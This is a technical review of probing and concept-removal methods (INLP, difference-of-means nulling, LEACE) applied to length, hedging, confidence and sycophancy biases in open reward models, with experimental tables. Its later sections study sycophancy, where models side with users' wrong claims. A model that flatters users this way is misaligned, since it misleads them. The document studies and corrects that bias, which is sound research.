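Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly distinguish words with male associations from words with female ones. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3 percent, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 percent. INLP thus removes only the information a linear probe can use. That is mostly sufficient for a reward model's final activation, since a linear head can't use anything else either. If INLP is applied at an earlier layer, the rest of the network might still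 recover the concept.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT, another early language model, needs to predict words. They removed each property from the final activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Accuracy was about 94 percent before any removal, because the input in this version of the test included the word to be predicted. The table gives accuracies in percent for four of the six properties.

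| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe on BERT's activations can detect where phrases start, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT apparently doesn't use it at the probed layer, though earlier layers may have. Part of speech clearly matters. The result for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, is much harder to interpret because removing them meant removing 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and removing that many directions of any kind destroys nearly all the information in them.

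Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests and found that INLP was too destructive in two of them. For dependency labels, INLP left BERT with 8.7 percent accuracy, but removing the same number of random directions left it with only 4.7 percent. They then removed one direction per label, the difference between that label's average activation and the average of the rest. Removing these 41 directions left 79.5 percent accuracy, compared with 94.0 percent after removing 41 random ones. So BERT does seem to use dependency labels, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 15 points, not the 85 measured with INLP. With LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a concept, accuracy fell by about 7 points. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the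 Bush* (2022) had already found that one projection based on means removed about as much gender information from word vectors as 35 rounds of INLP, with less disturbance to everything else.

Nulling the difference of means works well for a concept with two values because it gives both groups the same average activation, so any linear probe gives them the same average output. Because the logistic loss is convex, no linear probe can then achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activation. In Jiang's example, the difference of means points along (1, 1), and nulling it removes both copies of the label in one step. The guarantee covers only the data used to compute the means, and only the difference between the two groups. Length has many values, so a linear probe may still be able to read differences in length within the "long" group.

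Removing the direction that a trained probe finds does not guarantee that the information is gone. Jiang removed such directions from small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, removing one direction still reduced a network's accuracy by almost a third, although the information remained readable. In a pretrained model that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, removing one direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02 percent, but removing every readable direction eliminated nearly all of it.

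Nulling one direction tests how much a network depends on that direction, while repeatedly finding and removing such directions tests whether it can function without any linearly readable trace of the concept. The difference matters when correcting a reward model, because a bias may persist through a second copy of the concept. Fein and colleagues therefore use the repeated method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), to check their reward model results.

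A good intervention must also leave properties other than its target unchanged. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on both requirements. *Completeness* is how fully an intervention removes its target, and *selectivity* (not in Hewitt and Liang's sense) is how little it changes anything else. The paper combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, so an intervention that does nothing gets zero despite its perfect selectivity.

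### Directions that contain something else

As the earlier toy model showed, nulling a slightly wrong direction can make a score depend on length when it didn't before. An unbalanced sample is enough to produce such a direction. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, length and quality, and that the reward head is w = (0, 1). The model scores quality and ignores length. A researcher builds a length direction from a sample in which the long answers exceed the short ones by 2 units of length but are also better, by 1 unit of quality. The difference of means is (2, 1), which becomes p = (2, 1)/√5 when rescaled to length 1. Nulling p has the same effect as changing the head to

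w − (w·p)p = (0, 1) − (0.4, 0.2) = (−0.4, 0.8).

The model now deducts 0.4 points for every unit of length. Suppose one answer has length 1 and quality 1, and a better answer has length 4 and quality 2. The original head scores them 1 and 2. The edited head scores them 0.4 and 0, so the worse answer now ranks higher.

Some obvious checks would miss the mistake. In the researcher's own sample, long answers originally score 1 point higher on average, which looks like length bias. After nulling, the gap is −0.4 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0, so the bias seems to be gone. A comparison with random directions wouldn't reveal the problem either. The cosine between p and w is 0.45, while a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016, so p seems to matter a great deal, and it does, but only because it contains quality.

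Pairs of answers with equal quality and different lengths would expose the error, because the original head gives both answers in a pair the same score and the edited head doesn't. Such pairs also give a better direction. If the long answers differ from the short ones by (2, 0), then p = (1, 0) and w·p = 0, so nulling p leaves the head unchanged, as it should.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe the same failure in a classifier that predicts people's professions without using gender. After one round of INLP, it starts to use gender. They also prove that a probe can mix in a correlated feature even when the concept alone would separate the groups perfectly, because training favours the direction with the widest margin between the groups. For example, if the first coordinate is length, the second is the correlated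 feature, and the long answers lie at (1, 0.5) and the short ones at (−1, −0.5), then length alone separates them with a margin of 1 on each side. The direction (2, 1)/√5 has a margin of 1.12, so training favours it. The proof requires only that the correlated feature help separate the examples closest to the boundary.

In experiments on text classifiers, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more task information as the concept and the task became more correlated, until the classifier was just guessing. This also weakens the case for amnesic probing, since accuracy may fall because the removal took out other useful features along with the concept.

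Correlated features can account for much of a probe's accuracy. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object in an image classifier. For each object, such as a horse, they trained a second probe whose positive examples were images that the first probe had wrongly labelled as containing the object. The second probe averaged 74 percent accuracy on ordinary test images, even though none of its positive examples contained the object. The normal probe averaged 81 percent, and guessing would give 50. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, partly because the first probe's mistakes determined the second probe's training set. Even so, the accuracy results suggest that a probe can get most of its above-chance accuracy from correlated features, such as the stables and fields that often appear with horses.

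The worst case is a label that coincides exactly with the source of the data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B, and it did so with 100 percent accuracy. But each type of question came from its own benchmark, so a probe could do this by recognising the benchmark. When the researchers removed everything that source, number of options and response length could predict, accuracy fell to chance. Their conclusion that the probe detected only format is too strong. The source and the label matched exactly, so removing one also removed the other, and the experiment can't show whether the model represents types of reasoning. A sycophancy probe would have the same defect if its flattering answers came from one dataset and its honest answers from another.

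### One concept, several directions

Different methods can find different directions that detect a concept equally well, though researchers often speak of "the" length direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma chat models, with 144 training examples per concept. The researchers tested each direction for detection and for steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model generates text. A language model rated the steered text on whether the concept was present, how relevant the text was to the instruction and how fluent it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

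| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Word counts, no access to the model | 0.914 | – |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means and the linear probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means has more than twice the effect on the text. Marks and Tegmark's account of why the two directions differ would predict this. The sparse autoencoder steers better than the linear probe even though it is much worse at detection. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the sparse autoencoder's low ranking and reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

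Fein and colleagues chose the difference of means for reward models because AxBench ranked it highest for detection. Its lead over the linear probe in detection is not statistically significant, so the steering result seems a better reason for the choice, although steering a chat model isn't the same as nulling a direction in a reward model. A classifier that uses only word counts, without access to the model's internals, reaches 0.914, so a detection score of 0.94 provides little evidence about what the model represents beyond the words in the text.

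The direction found also depends on the training examples. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares two difference-of-means directions for the same behaviour, built from different sets of examples. Their cosine similarity was 0.80 in one model, 0.26 in a second and −0.01 in a third. Directions found by optimisation were almost orthogonal to both, yet had comparable effects on behaviour.

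The difference of means is particularly weak here because it captures anything all the positive examples share. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) edits prompts to bring out six internal states and finds that the mean differences all point in nearly the same direction. The paper attributes this to a shared signal that the prompt had been modified. Trained probes for the same six states were nearly orthogonal. In reward model experiments, a language model often rewrites answers to make them longer or more flattering, so a difference of means could easily also capture whether a model rewrote the answer.

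A low cosine doesn't always mean that two directions detect different things. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but their readings across the data have a correlation of 0.83, because both mostly reflect the first coordinate. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses this correlation as a measure of similarity:

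cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It explained 98 percent of the variation in how well truth probes transferred from one domain to another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent. For predicting whether a probe will work on new data, the weighted version is clearly better. The effect of nulling a direction on the score still depends on the ordinary dot product with w, so directions with nearly identical readings can require quite different edits to the head.

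A probe can transfer poorly for more than one reason. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations from actual examples, without losing accuracy. Researchers can then read the texts that define the direction. Recomputing the sum from the same texts in a fine-tuned model also accounts for simple shifts and rotations of the activation space, which in some cases partly explained why the original model's probe worked badly after fine-tuning. If a length probe fails when moved from a language model to its reward model, that therefore doesn't prove that preference training changed how the model represents length.

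### A checklist for a claimed direction

1. Control label: train the same kind of probe on a random label shared by all answers to a prompt or from a source, and train a classifier on word counts alone. The real probe should clearly beat both.
2. Matched pairs: build the direction from pairs of answers to one prompt that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. Before editing anything, check that the model scores the two answers in such pairs differently.
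3. Transfer to new data: apply the direction unchanged to other prompts and to answers from other writers. Include answers that express the concept in a different way, such as hedges with new wording.
4. Intervention: null the direction and measure the score gap on new matched pairs, along with the model's accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. Then train a fresh probe on the nulled activations to see whether the concept is still there.
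5. Random-direction baseline: repeat the intervention with the same number of random directions. Jiang also uses random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's, within 20 percent, because nulling a direction with hardly any variation does little in any network.

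## Length and hedging directions in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested nulling on five open reward models. Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training recipe. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and DeBERTa is an older, weaker model from 2023. For each bias, the team wrote contrasting answers to the same question and took the difference between their mean activations at the last token of the final layer. They then nulled that direction and compared scores before and after.

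### Short and long solutions to maths problems

For length, they used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Maths suits this because a solution can be made several times longer without changing whether it is right. A chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted each problem 100 times, and the team sampled one correct solution and one incorrect one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The team then asked the same model to rewrite each correct solution at two to three times the length, with more explanation and context. These rewrites averaged 477 words. The length direction is the average activation of the long correct solutions minus that of the short correct ones.

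The test measures how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. This rate, given in percent in the table, should be the same whether the correct solution is short or long.

| Reward model | Short correct, original | Short correct, nulled | Long correct, original | Long correct, nulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
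| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when the two are about the same length. Its 83.7 percent accuracy on long solutions came from a preference for length, which happened to favor the correct answer. Nulling removes that preference, and accuracy falls to about chance, which is a sign that the correction worked.

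Correcting a bias by retraining can have the same side effect. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) retrained a 9-billion-parameter reward model, giving some preference pairs more weight than others. They tested it on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points when the incorrect answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but fell by 14.0 points when the correct answer was the more elaborate one. The original model had apparently been getting many of those last pairs right because it favored the more elaborate style.

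The four newer models favor short solutions, the opposite of DeBERTa's bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B picks the correct solution 81.2 percent of the time when it is short, but only 56.2 percent of the time when it is long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by the developers, who curated their training data to discourage a preference for long answers. Nulling the same kind of direction raises AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long solutions to 75.5 percent. Skywork-Llama-8B gains only 2.1 points, which isn't statistically significant, and most of its original gap remains.

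Some of this success follows from the method, since nulling a difference of means always closes the average gap in the examples used to compute it and should narrow the gap in similar ones. The penalty may also be partly justified, because an 8-billion-parameter model that has to triple the length of a solution may add padding or mistakes, which a good reward model should score lower.

### Where the bias has changed sign

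The reversal may not extend far beyond these maths solutions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that Skywork-Qwen-8B is right on 91.9 percent of RM-Bench pairs when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and on 70.1 percent when the incorrect answer does. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B scores 90.3 and 54.8 percent. A model that generally penalised length should tend to show the opposite pattern, but RM-Bench varies Markdown formatting along with length, so formatting may account for some of the gap.

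Fein and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied the maths direction to a broader benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who also trained the AllenAI model, collected its 1,865 prompts on topics from factual accuracy to safety, most of them with one good answer and three bad ones. Before any correction, all five reward models gave higher scores to longer answers on this benchmark.

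Nulling cut the correlation between length and score from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa. But it raised the correlation from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, and by 0.01 to 0.04 for the three Skywork models. These correlations were already positive, so an edit meant to make the models neutral about length moved the correlations further from zero. Fein and colleagues nevertheless regard the increases as the intended effect, because the correction removes a penalty on long answers.

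That may be harmless, since the longer answers in the benchmark may deserve their higher scores. The correlations can't show whether this is the case, partly because they pool answers to different prompts.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A reward model can score the shorter answer to each prompt higher and still show a strong positive correlation between length and score when answers to different prompts are pooled. Suppose a request for a quick fact gets answers of 50 and 100 words, which score 2 and 1, and a request for an essay gets answers of 500 and 550 words, which score 6 and 5. The correlation across all four answers is 0.94 only because the essay answers are longer and score higher than the quick-fact answers.

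Removing the pooled correlation makes this model worse. The best-fit line through the four data points rises by about 0.0085 points per word. Subtracting that line from the scores brings the pooled correlation to zero but widens the shorter answer's lead from 1 point to 1.43 on both prompts.

The calibration method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) runs the same risk. It treats each score as the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, it pools many scored answers and fits a smooth curve of score against length in characters, then subtracts that curve from the scores. The method needs only the scores, not activations, and can handle 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor.

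On the original RewardBench, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.293 to 0.023 across 33 reward models. Calibration combined with a fixed penalty per character raised their accuracy by an average of 3.11 points. Calibration assumes that, on average, true quality doesn't depend on length, so it can remove credit that longer answers deserve, as ArmoRM's verbosity adjustment can.

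### Picking the best of 64 answers

Fein and colleagues compared nulling with calibration in best-of-N sampling, where only the relative scores of answers to the same prompt matter. A small chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The prompts came from GSM8K and from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. For AlpacaEval, they fitted both corrections on 293 prompts and tested them on 512 others.

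The table gives the average correlation between length and score within a prompt, and a length-adjusted win rate. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which AlpacaEval's automatic judge preferred the answer picked with the correction to the one picked without it. A correction that makes no difference would get 50 percent.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, nulled | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, nulled | Win rate, calibrated |
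|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2 | 48.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7 | 48.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

Before correction, only AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised longer answers to these open-ended prompts. The three Skywork models slightly favoured longer answers, although they had penalised long maths solutions.

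Calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation, its own measure of success, from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average size within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and all three Skywork models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. Nulling reduced the within-prompt average to 0.035. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analyse the same results and conclude that a correction can pass a pooled test and still fail where selection takes place.

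On the maths problems, calibration erred in the other direction, leaving all five models scoring longer solutions higher. The average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096 after calibration but fell to 0.007 after nulling. This is probably because harder problems lead to longer solutions and lower scores, so the pooled curve slopes downwards and subtracting it rewards length.

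The comparison somewhat favours nulling. The nulling direction came from long and short answers to the same prompt, whereas the calibration curve came from answers pooled across prompts. The team also left the calibration strength at its default of 1, though Huang and colleagues had found that about 1.4 worked best on RewardBench. A fairer comparison would use a calibration method that estimates the effect of length from differences between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues recommend corrections that aren't affected by offsets between prompts.

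Nulling also did little to improve the answers the reward models picked. The three Skywork models won between 51.5 and 51.8 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval. On the maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent because DeBERTa improved from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. The average for the other four models changed by less than 0.1 points.

Nulling brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's within-prompt correlation with length close to zero, as intended, but the judge preferred its new choices only 46.2 percent of the time. This model gained the most on long maths solutions. Its AlpacaEval direction probably contained something useful besides length. Lamparth and colleagues count the 46.2 percent result as a failed correction. They didn't measure other features, so they can't tell whether nulling removed a useful signal or made the model rely more on some other feature. They also warn that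 the length-adjusted win rate can itself shift when the selected answers change in length.

### What a five-point margin allows

Fein and colleagues say that their corrections do not significantly reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2. Average accuracy across the five models was 70.1 percent before nulling the length direction and 69.3 percent after. They used a non-inferiority test, which is a test of whether a loss larger than a chosen margin can be ruled out, and set the margin at 5 percentage points.

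They chose it to match the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. In Malik and colleagues' published ranking, those models range from 84.1 to 79.5 percent. A correction could therefore move the best model down to fifth place and still count as harmless.

The results for individual models are more informative than the average. Skywork-Llama-8B went from 89.4 to 89.5 percent and Skywork-Qwen-8B stayed at 85.4, so length nulling seems harmless for these two by this measure. AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 79.8 to 77.9 percent, a net loss of roughly 35 prompts, and still passed. DeBERTa fell from 26.4 to 24.2 percent, but it started close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers, so its result can't show whether length nulling does harm. Including it in the average makes a large loss harder to detect.

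### Hedged answers

Reward models also tend to penalise hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The annotated data showed a similar bias against hedging, but none in favour of confident wording.

Fein and colleagues built their hedging direction from pairs that give the same answer to the same question. The hedged version always begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the direct version always begins "The answer is". These pairs are much better matched than the maths solutions, but a direction built from one hedging phrase might detect only that phrase.

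The team argues that a capable reward model should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. They tested this on multiple-choice questions from four datasets. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After nulling, hedging changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model.

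The next table averages the detailed results over the four newer models and four datasets, with equal weight for each. The figures are percentages of comparisons.

| Comparison | Original | Nulled |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | 12 | 63 |
| Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | 45 | 70 |
| Direct correct answer beats hedged one, on questions the model gets right | 97 | 67 |
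| Direct correct answer beats hedged one, on questions the model gets wrong | 88 | 40 |

The change also weakens the preference for direct answers when they are warranted. On questions that a reward model gets right, it now scores the hedged version above the direct one about a third of the time, up from 3 percent. A policy trained on these scores might learn to hedge unnecessarily.

On the other hand, the preference now depends more on whether the model gets the question right. Before nulling, the models favoured the direct version almost regardless, and the strength of that preference differed by only 9 points between questions they got right and questions they got wrong. After nulling, the difference was 27 points. Nulling the average effect of the hedge brings the overall preference closer to even, and the remaining preference varies sensibly with the question.

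The hedging direction also responds to hedges outside the template. On RewardBench 2, nulling it changed which answer a reward model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed on a scale from 1 to 10, and was not told which answer was preferred after nulling. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40, a modest but statistically clear difference.

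Nulling can also change the scale of the scores. Removing the hedging direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B narrowed the average lead of good answers over bad ones on RewardBench 2 from 10.7 points to 7.6, and in another Skywork model the lead shrank from 20.2 to 5.2. Removing any direction aligned with the reward head shortens the head's vector, which tends to compress the scores even if the direction represents quality. The narrowing therefore does not by itself show that a spurious advantage has gone, though Fein and colleagues take it as a sign of this. Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy, which rose slightly from 85.4 to 86.0 percent, is better evidence. The change of scale could still matter when a policy is trained on the scores.

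### Stated confidence and answer position

In a related experiment on stated confidence, the team appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and noted which version the reward model scored highest. They then measured how that confidence level correlated with whether the model had picked the correct answer from the options. A well-calibrated model should favour high confidence mainly on questions it gets right. They built a direction for each of the three levels and removed all three together, at several strengths α.

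| Reward model | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |

Removing the confidence direction completely (α = 1) more than doubles the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cuts it by more than half for AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B. The two Llama-based models were the best calibrated before removal. Their confidence directions probably contained useful information about whether an answer was right, as well as a general preference for confident wording.

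At α = 1.5, the correlation almost disappears in all three Skywork models. An α above 1 reverses the directions' effect on the score, so a model that favoured high confidence on nearly every question may now favour low confidence on nearly every question, and neither preference depends on whether the answer is correct. The best α differs between models, and a developer would need questions with known answers to find it.

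Fein and colleagues also found position bias, a tendency to score an answer differently depending on its place in a list of options. They measured it as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions of the correct answer (A, B, C or D). On multiple-choice maths questions, nulling reduced this from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, and had no effect for Skywork-Llama-8B.

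### What the length direction contains

Fein and colleagues tested whether each bias occupies a single direction by running one round of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and training a new probe. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, about chance. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, and they suggest that this smaller model encodes length along several directions.

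They may be right, but INLP removes a trained probe's direction, whereas their correction removes a difference of means. In Jiang's example of a label stored twice, removing the difference of means removes both copies. The 0.770 therefore doesn't show that length remains after the correction.

A large drop in AUROC doesn't guarantee a good correction. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the cleanest drop for length but the largest remaining gap between short and long maths solutions, at 6.4 points. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's AUROC for answer position fell from 0.889 to 0.511 after one removal, but nulling position barely reduced the model's bias.

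It is also unclear how much of the direction represents length. The long maths solutions had three times as many words as the short ones, but they also had more explanation, more detailed steps and more context. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides an answer's quality into desirability, which includes trustworthiness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does. The maths rewrites presumably increase both information mass and word count, so nulling their direction could remove the reward for information as well as for length.

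Extra explanation may add little to a school maths solution, but it can be the main purpose of an answer to an open question. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which two other methods of removing length bias each lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators preferred the longer answer.

For the AlpacaEval experiment, Fein and colleagues built a new direction instead of reusing the maths one. They used the two longest and two shortest of the 64 answers to each prompt, because they found that the choice of examples matters for open-ended questions. The AlpacaEval results therefore support the method but don't show that the maths direction transfers. The evidence for transfer comes from RewardBench 2, where the maths direction removed most of DeBERTa's length correlation but increased AllenAI's.

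The new direction may capture quality as well as length, because nobody matched the long and short answers for quality. The longest of 64 answers from a 1-billion-parameter model may be thorough or may ramble, and the shortest may be concise or incomplete. If some of those differences helped AllenAI-Llama-8B score quality, nulling the direction would explain its poor win rate.

Length can also correlate with other concepts. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight chat models to people Reddit users had judged in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length direction computed from such answers could therefore include some disagreement with the user. Models may also write longer answers when they are unsure, in which case the direction would include some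 hedging.

A cleaner experiment would use two long versions of each maths solution, one that only repeats itself and one that adds useful steps, and compute a separate direction for each type. If the newer reward models penalise only the repetition, their apparent overcorrection of length bias is partly a reasonable penalty for padding, and nulling it would be a mistake.

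## Sycophancy directions in reward models

Whether an answer is sycophantic depends partly on what the user believes and whether the user is right, whereas a researcher can measure length from the answer alone. A good reward model should favour agreement with a user who is right, so a correction has to lower the reward only for agreeing with a user who is wrong.

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe to detect sycophancy in a reward model's activations and subtracted the probe's output from the reward.

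### Agreement combined with falsity

Their first training examples were survey questions on which the user states an opinion, and they labelled every agreeing answer as sycophantic. They noticed that a probe trained only on these would flag any agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round. So they added questions with a correct answer, in which the user claims that a film review is positive or negative and the assistant says which it is. They labelled these answers according to who was right.

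| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | Agrees: not sycophantic | Disagrees: not sycophantic |
| Assistant is wrong | Disagrees: just wrong | Agrees: sycophantic |

The assistant agrees with the user in two of the four cells, but only the cell where it agrees with a false claim counts as sycophancy here.

A linear probe can still represent this combination. Let a be 1 if the answer agrees with the user and f be 1 if the answer is false. Then a + f equals 2 for a sycophantic answer and at most 1 for any other answer, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them.

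Subtracting a + f from the reward also has the right effect on rankings. If the user is wrong, the sycophantic answer loses 2 points and the correct answer loses none. If the user is right, the correct answer loses 1 point for agreeing and the wrong answer loses 1 for being false, so the gap between them doesn't change. Subtracting a alone would lower only the correct answer's reward in that second case. This method requires activations that represent falsity as well as agreement, because otherwise the probe can detect only agreement.

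### Subtracting the probe's output from the reward

The full training set had 398 examples: 100 survey questions, 100 film reviews, 106 answers to open questions and 92 comments on poems. For the open questions and poems, the probe's input was the average activation over the answer's tokens. Papadatos and Freedman tried every layer and chose layer 16, where the probe classified 94 percent of held-out examples correctly.

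The probe's raw output, before the sigmoid, serves as a sycophancy score S, and the adjusted reward is

R′ = R − λS.

To set λ, they generated 32 comments on each poem in a set and measured how much R and S varied among the comments. They chose λ so that the standard deviation of λS was on average 0.75 times that of R, which gives the original reward somewhat more influence.

Subtracting λS differs from nulling in two ways. Nulling has no effect on the score if the reward head gives the direction no weight, whereas subtracting λS penalises sycophancy even if the original reward didn't depend on it. And because S comes from a middle layer, subtracting it amounts to adding a second reward head, and can't be written as an edit to w.

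In the test, the chat model OpenChat-3.5 commented on each poem three times: with no opinion from the user, after "I really like the poem" and after "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 then judged whether each opinion had made the comment more positive than the neutral version. The *positivity gap* is the percentage of comments that became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus the percentage that did when the user disliked it. An assistant that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero. Starling-LM, a chat model trained by reinforcement learning, had a gap of 63 points (70 percent minus 7).

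The researchers then used two reward models for best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32. With the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM, tested on 300 poems, the gap grew with N under the original reward and shrank under the adjusted one. The smaller Starling-RM, tested on 100 poems, did not have the bias that the penalty was meant to correct, since the gap shrank even under the original reward. The adjustment made it shrink faster.

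The probe may be detecting strong opinions rather than sycophancy. In the poem examples used for training, the sycophantic comments were enthusiastic or harsh, to match the user's opinion, and the others were neutral, so a probe that detected strong opinions would label them correctly. If so, best-of-N sampling would select bland comments, which would also narrow the gap. Papadatos and Freedman didn't measure whether the selected comments were more useful.

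The probe's 94 percent accuracy also doesn't rule out that it detects agreement rather than sycophancy. If the assistant agrees with a correct user in a quarter of the film review examples, that is about 25 of the 398 examples, or 6 percent. A probe that classified all agreement as sycophantic could get those wrong and still reach 94 percent. The probe also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on a set of political questions it wasn't trained on, but those answers also agree with the user.

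### Nulling agreement in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models and got less encouraging results. In their template, the user asks a question and adds "I think the answer is" followed by a suggestion. Positive examples give the suggested answer, and negative examples give a different one. They nulled the difference of means, as they had for length and hedging.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model sided with the user before any correction. It covers only questions that the reward model gets right without a suggestion.

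| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |

Ideally the first column would be 0 and the second 100. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never abandons a correct answer that the user endorses, so its 58.3 percent is probably nearly all deference. DeBERTa's 63.3 percent is harder to interpret because it also abandons the correct answer 40 percent of the time when the user *endorses* it, even though it had picked that answer unaided on all these questions. Adding a sentence to the prompt seems to disturb DeBERTa's scores regardless of the sentence's content.

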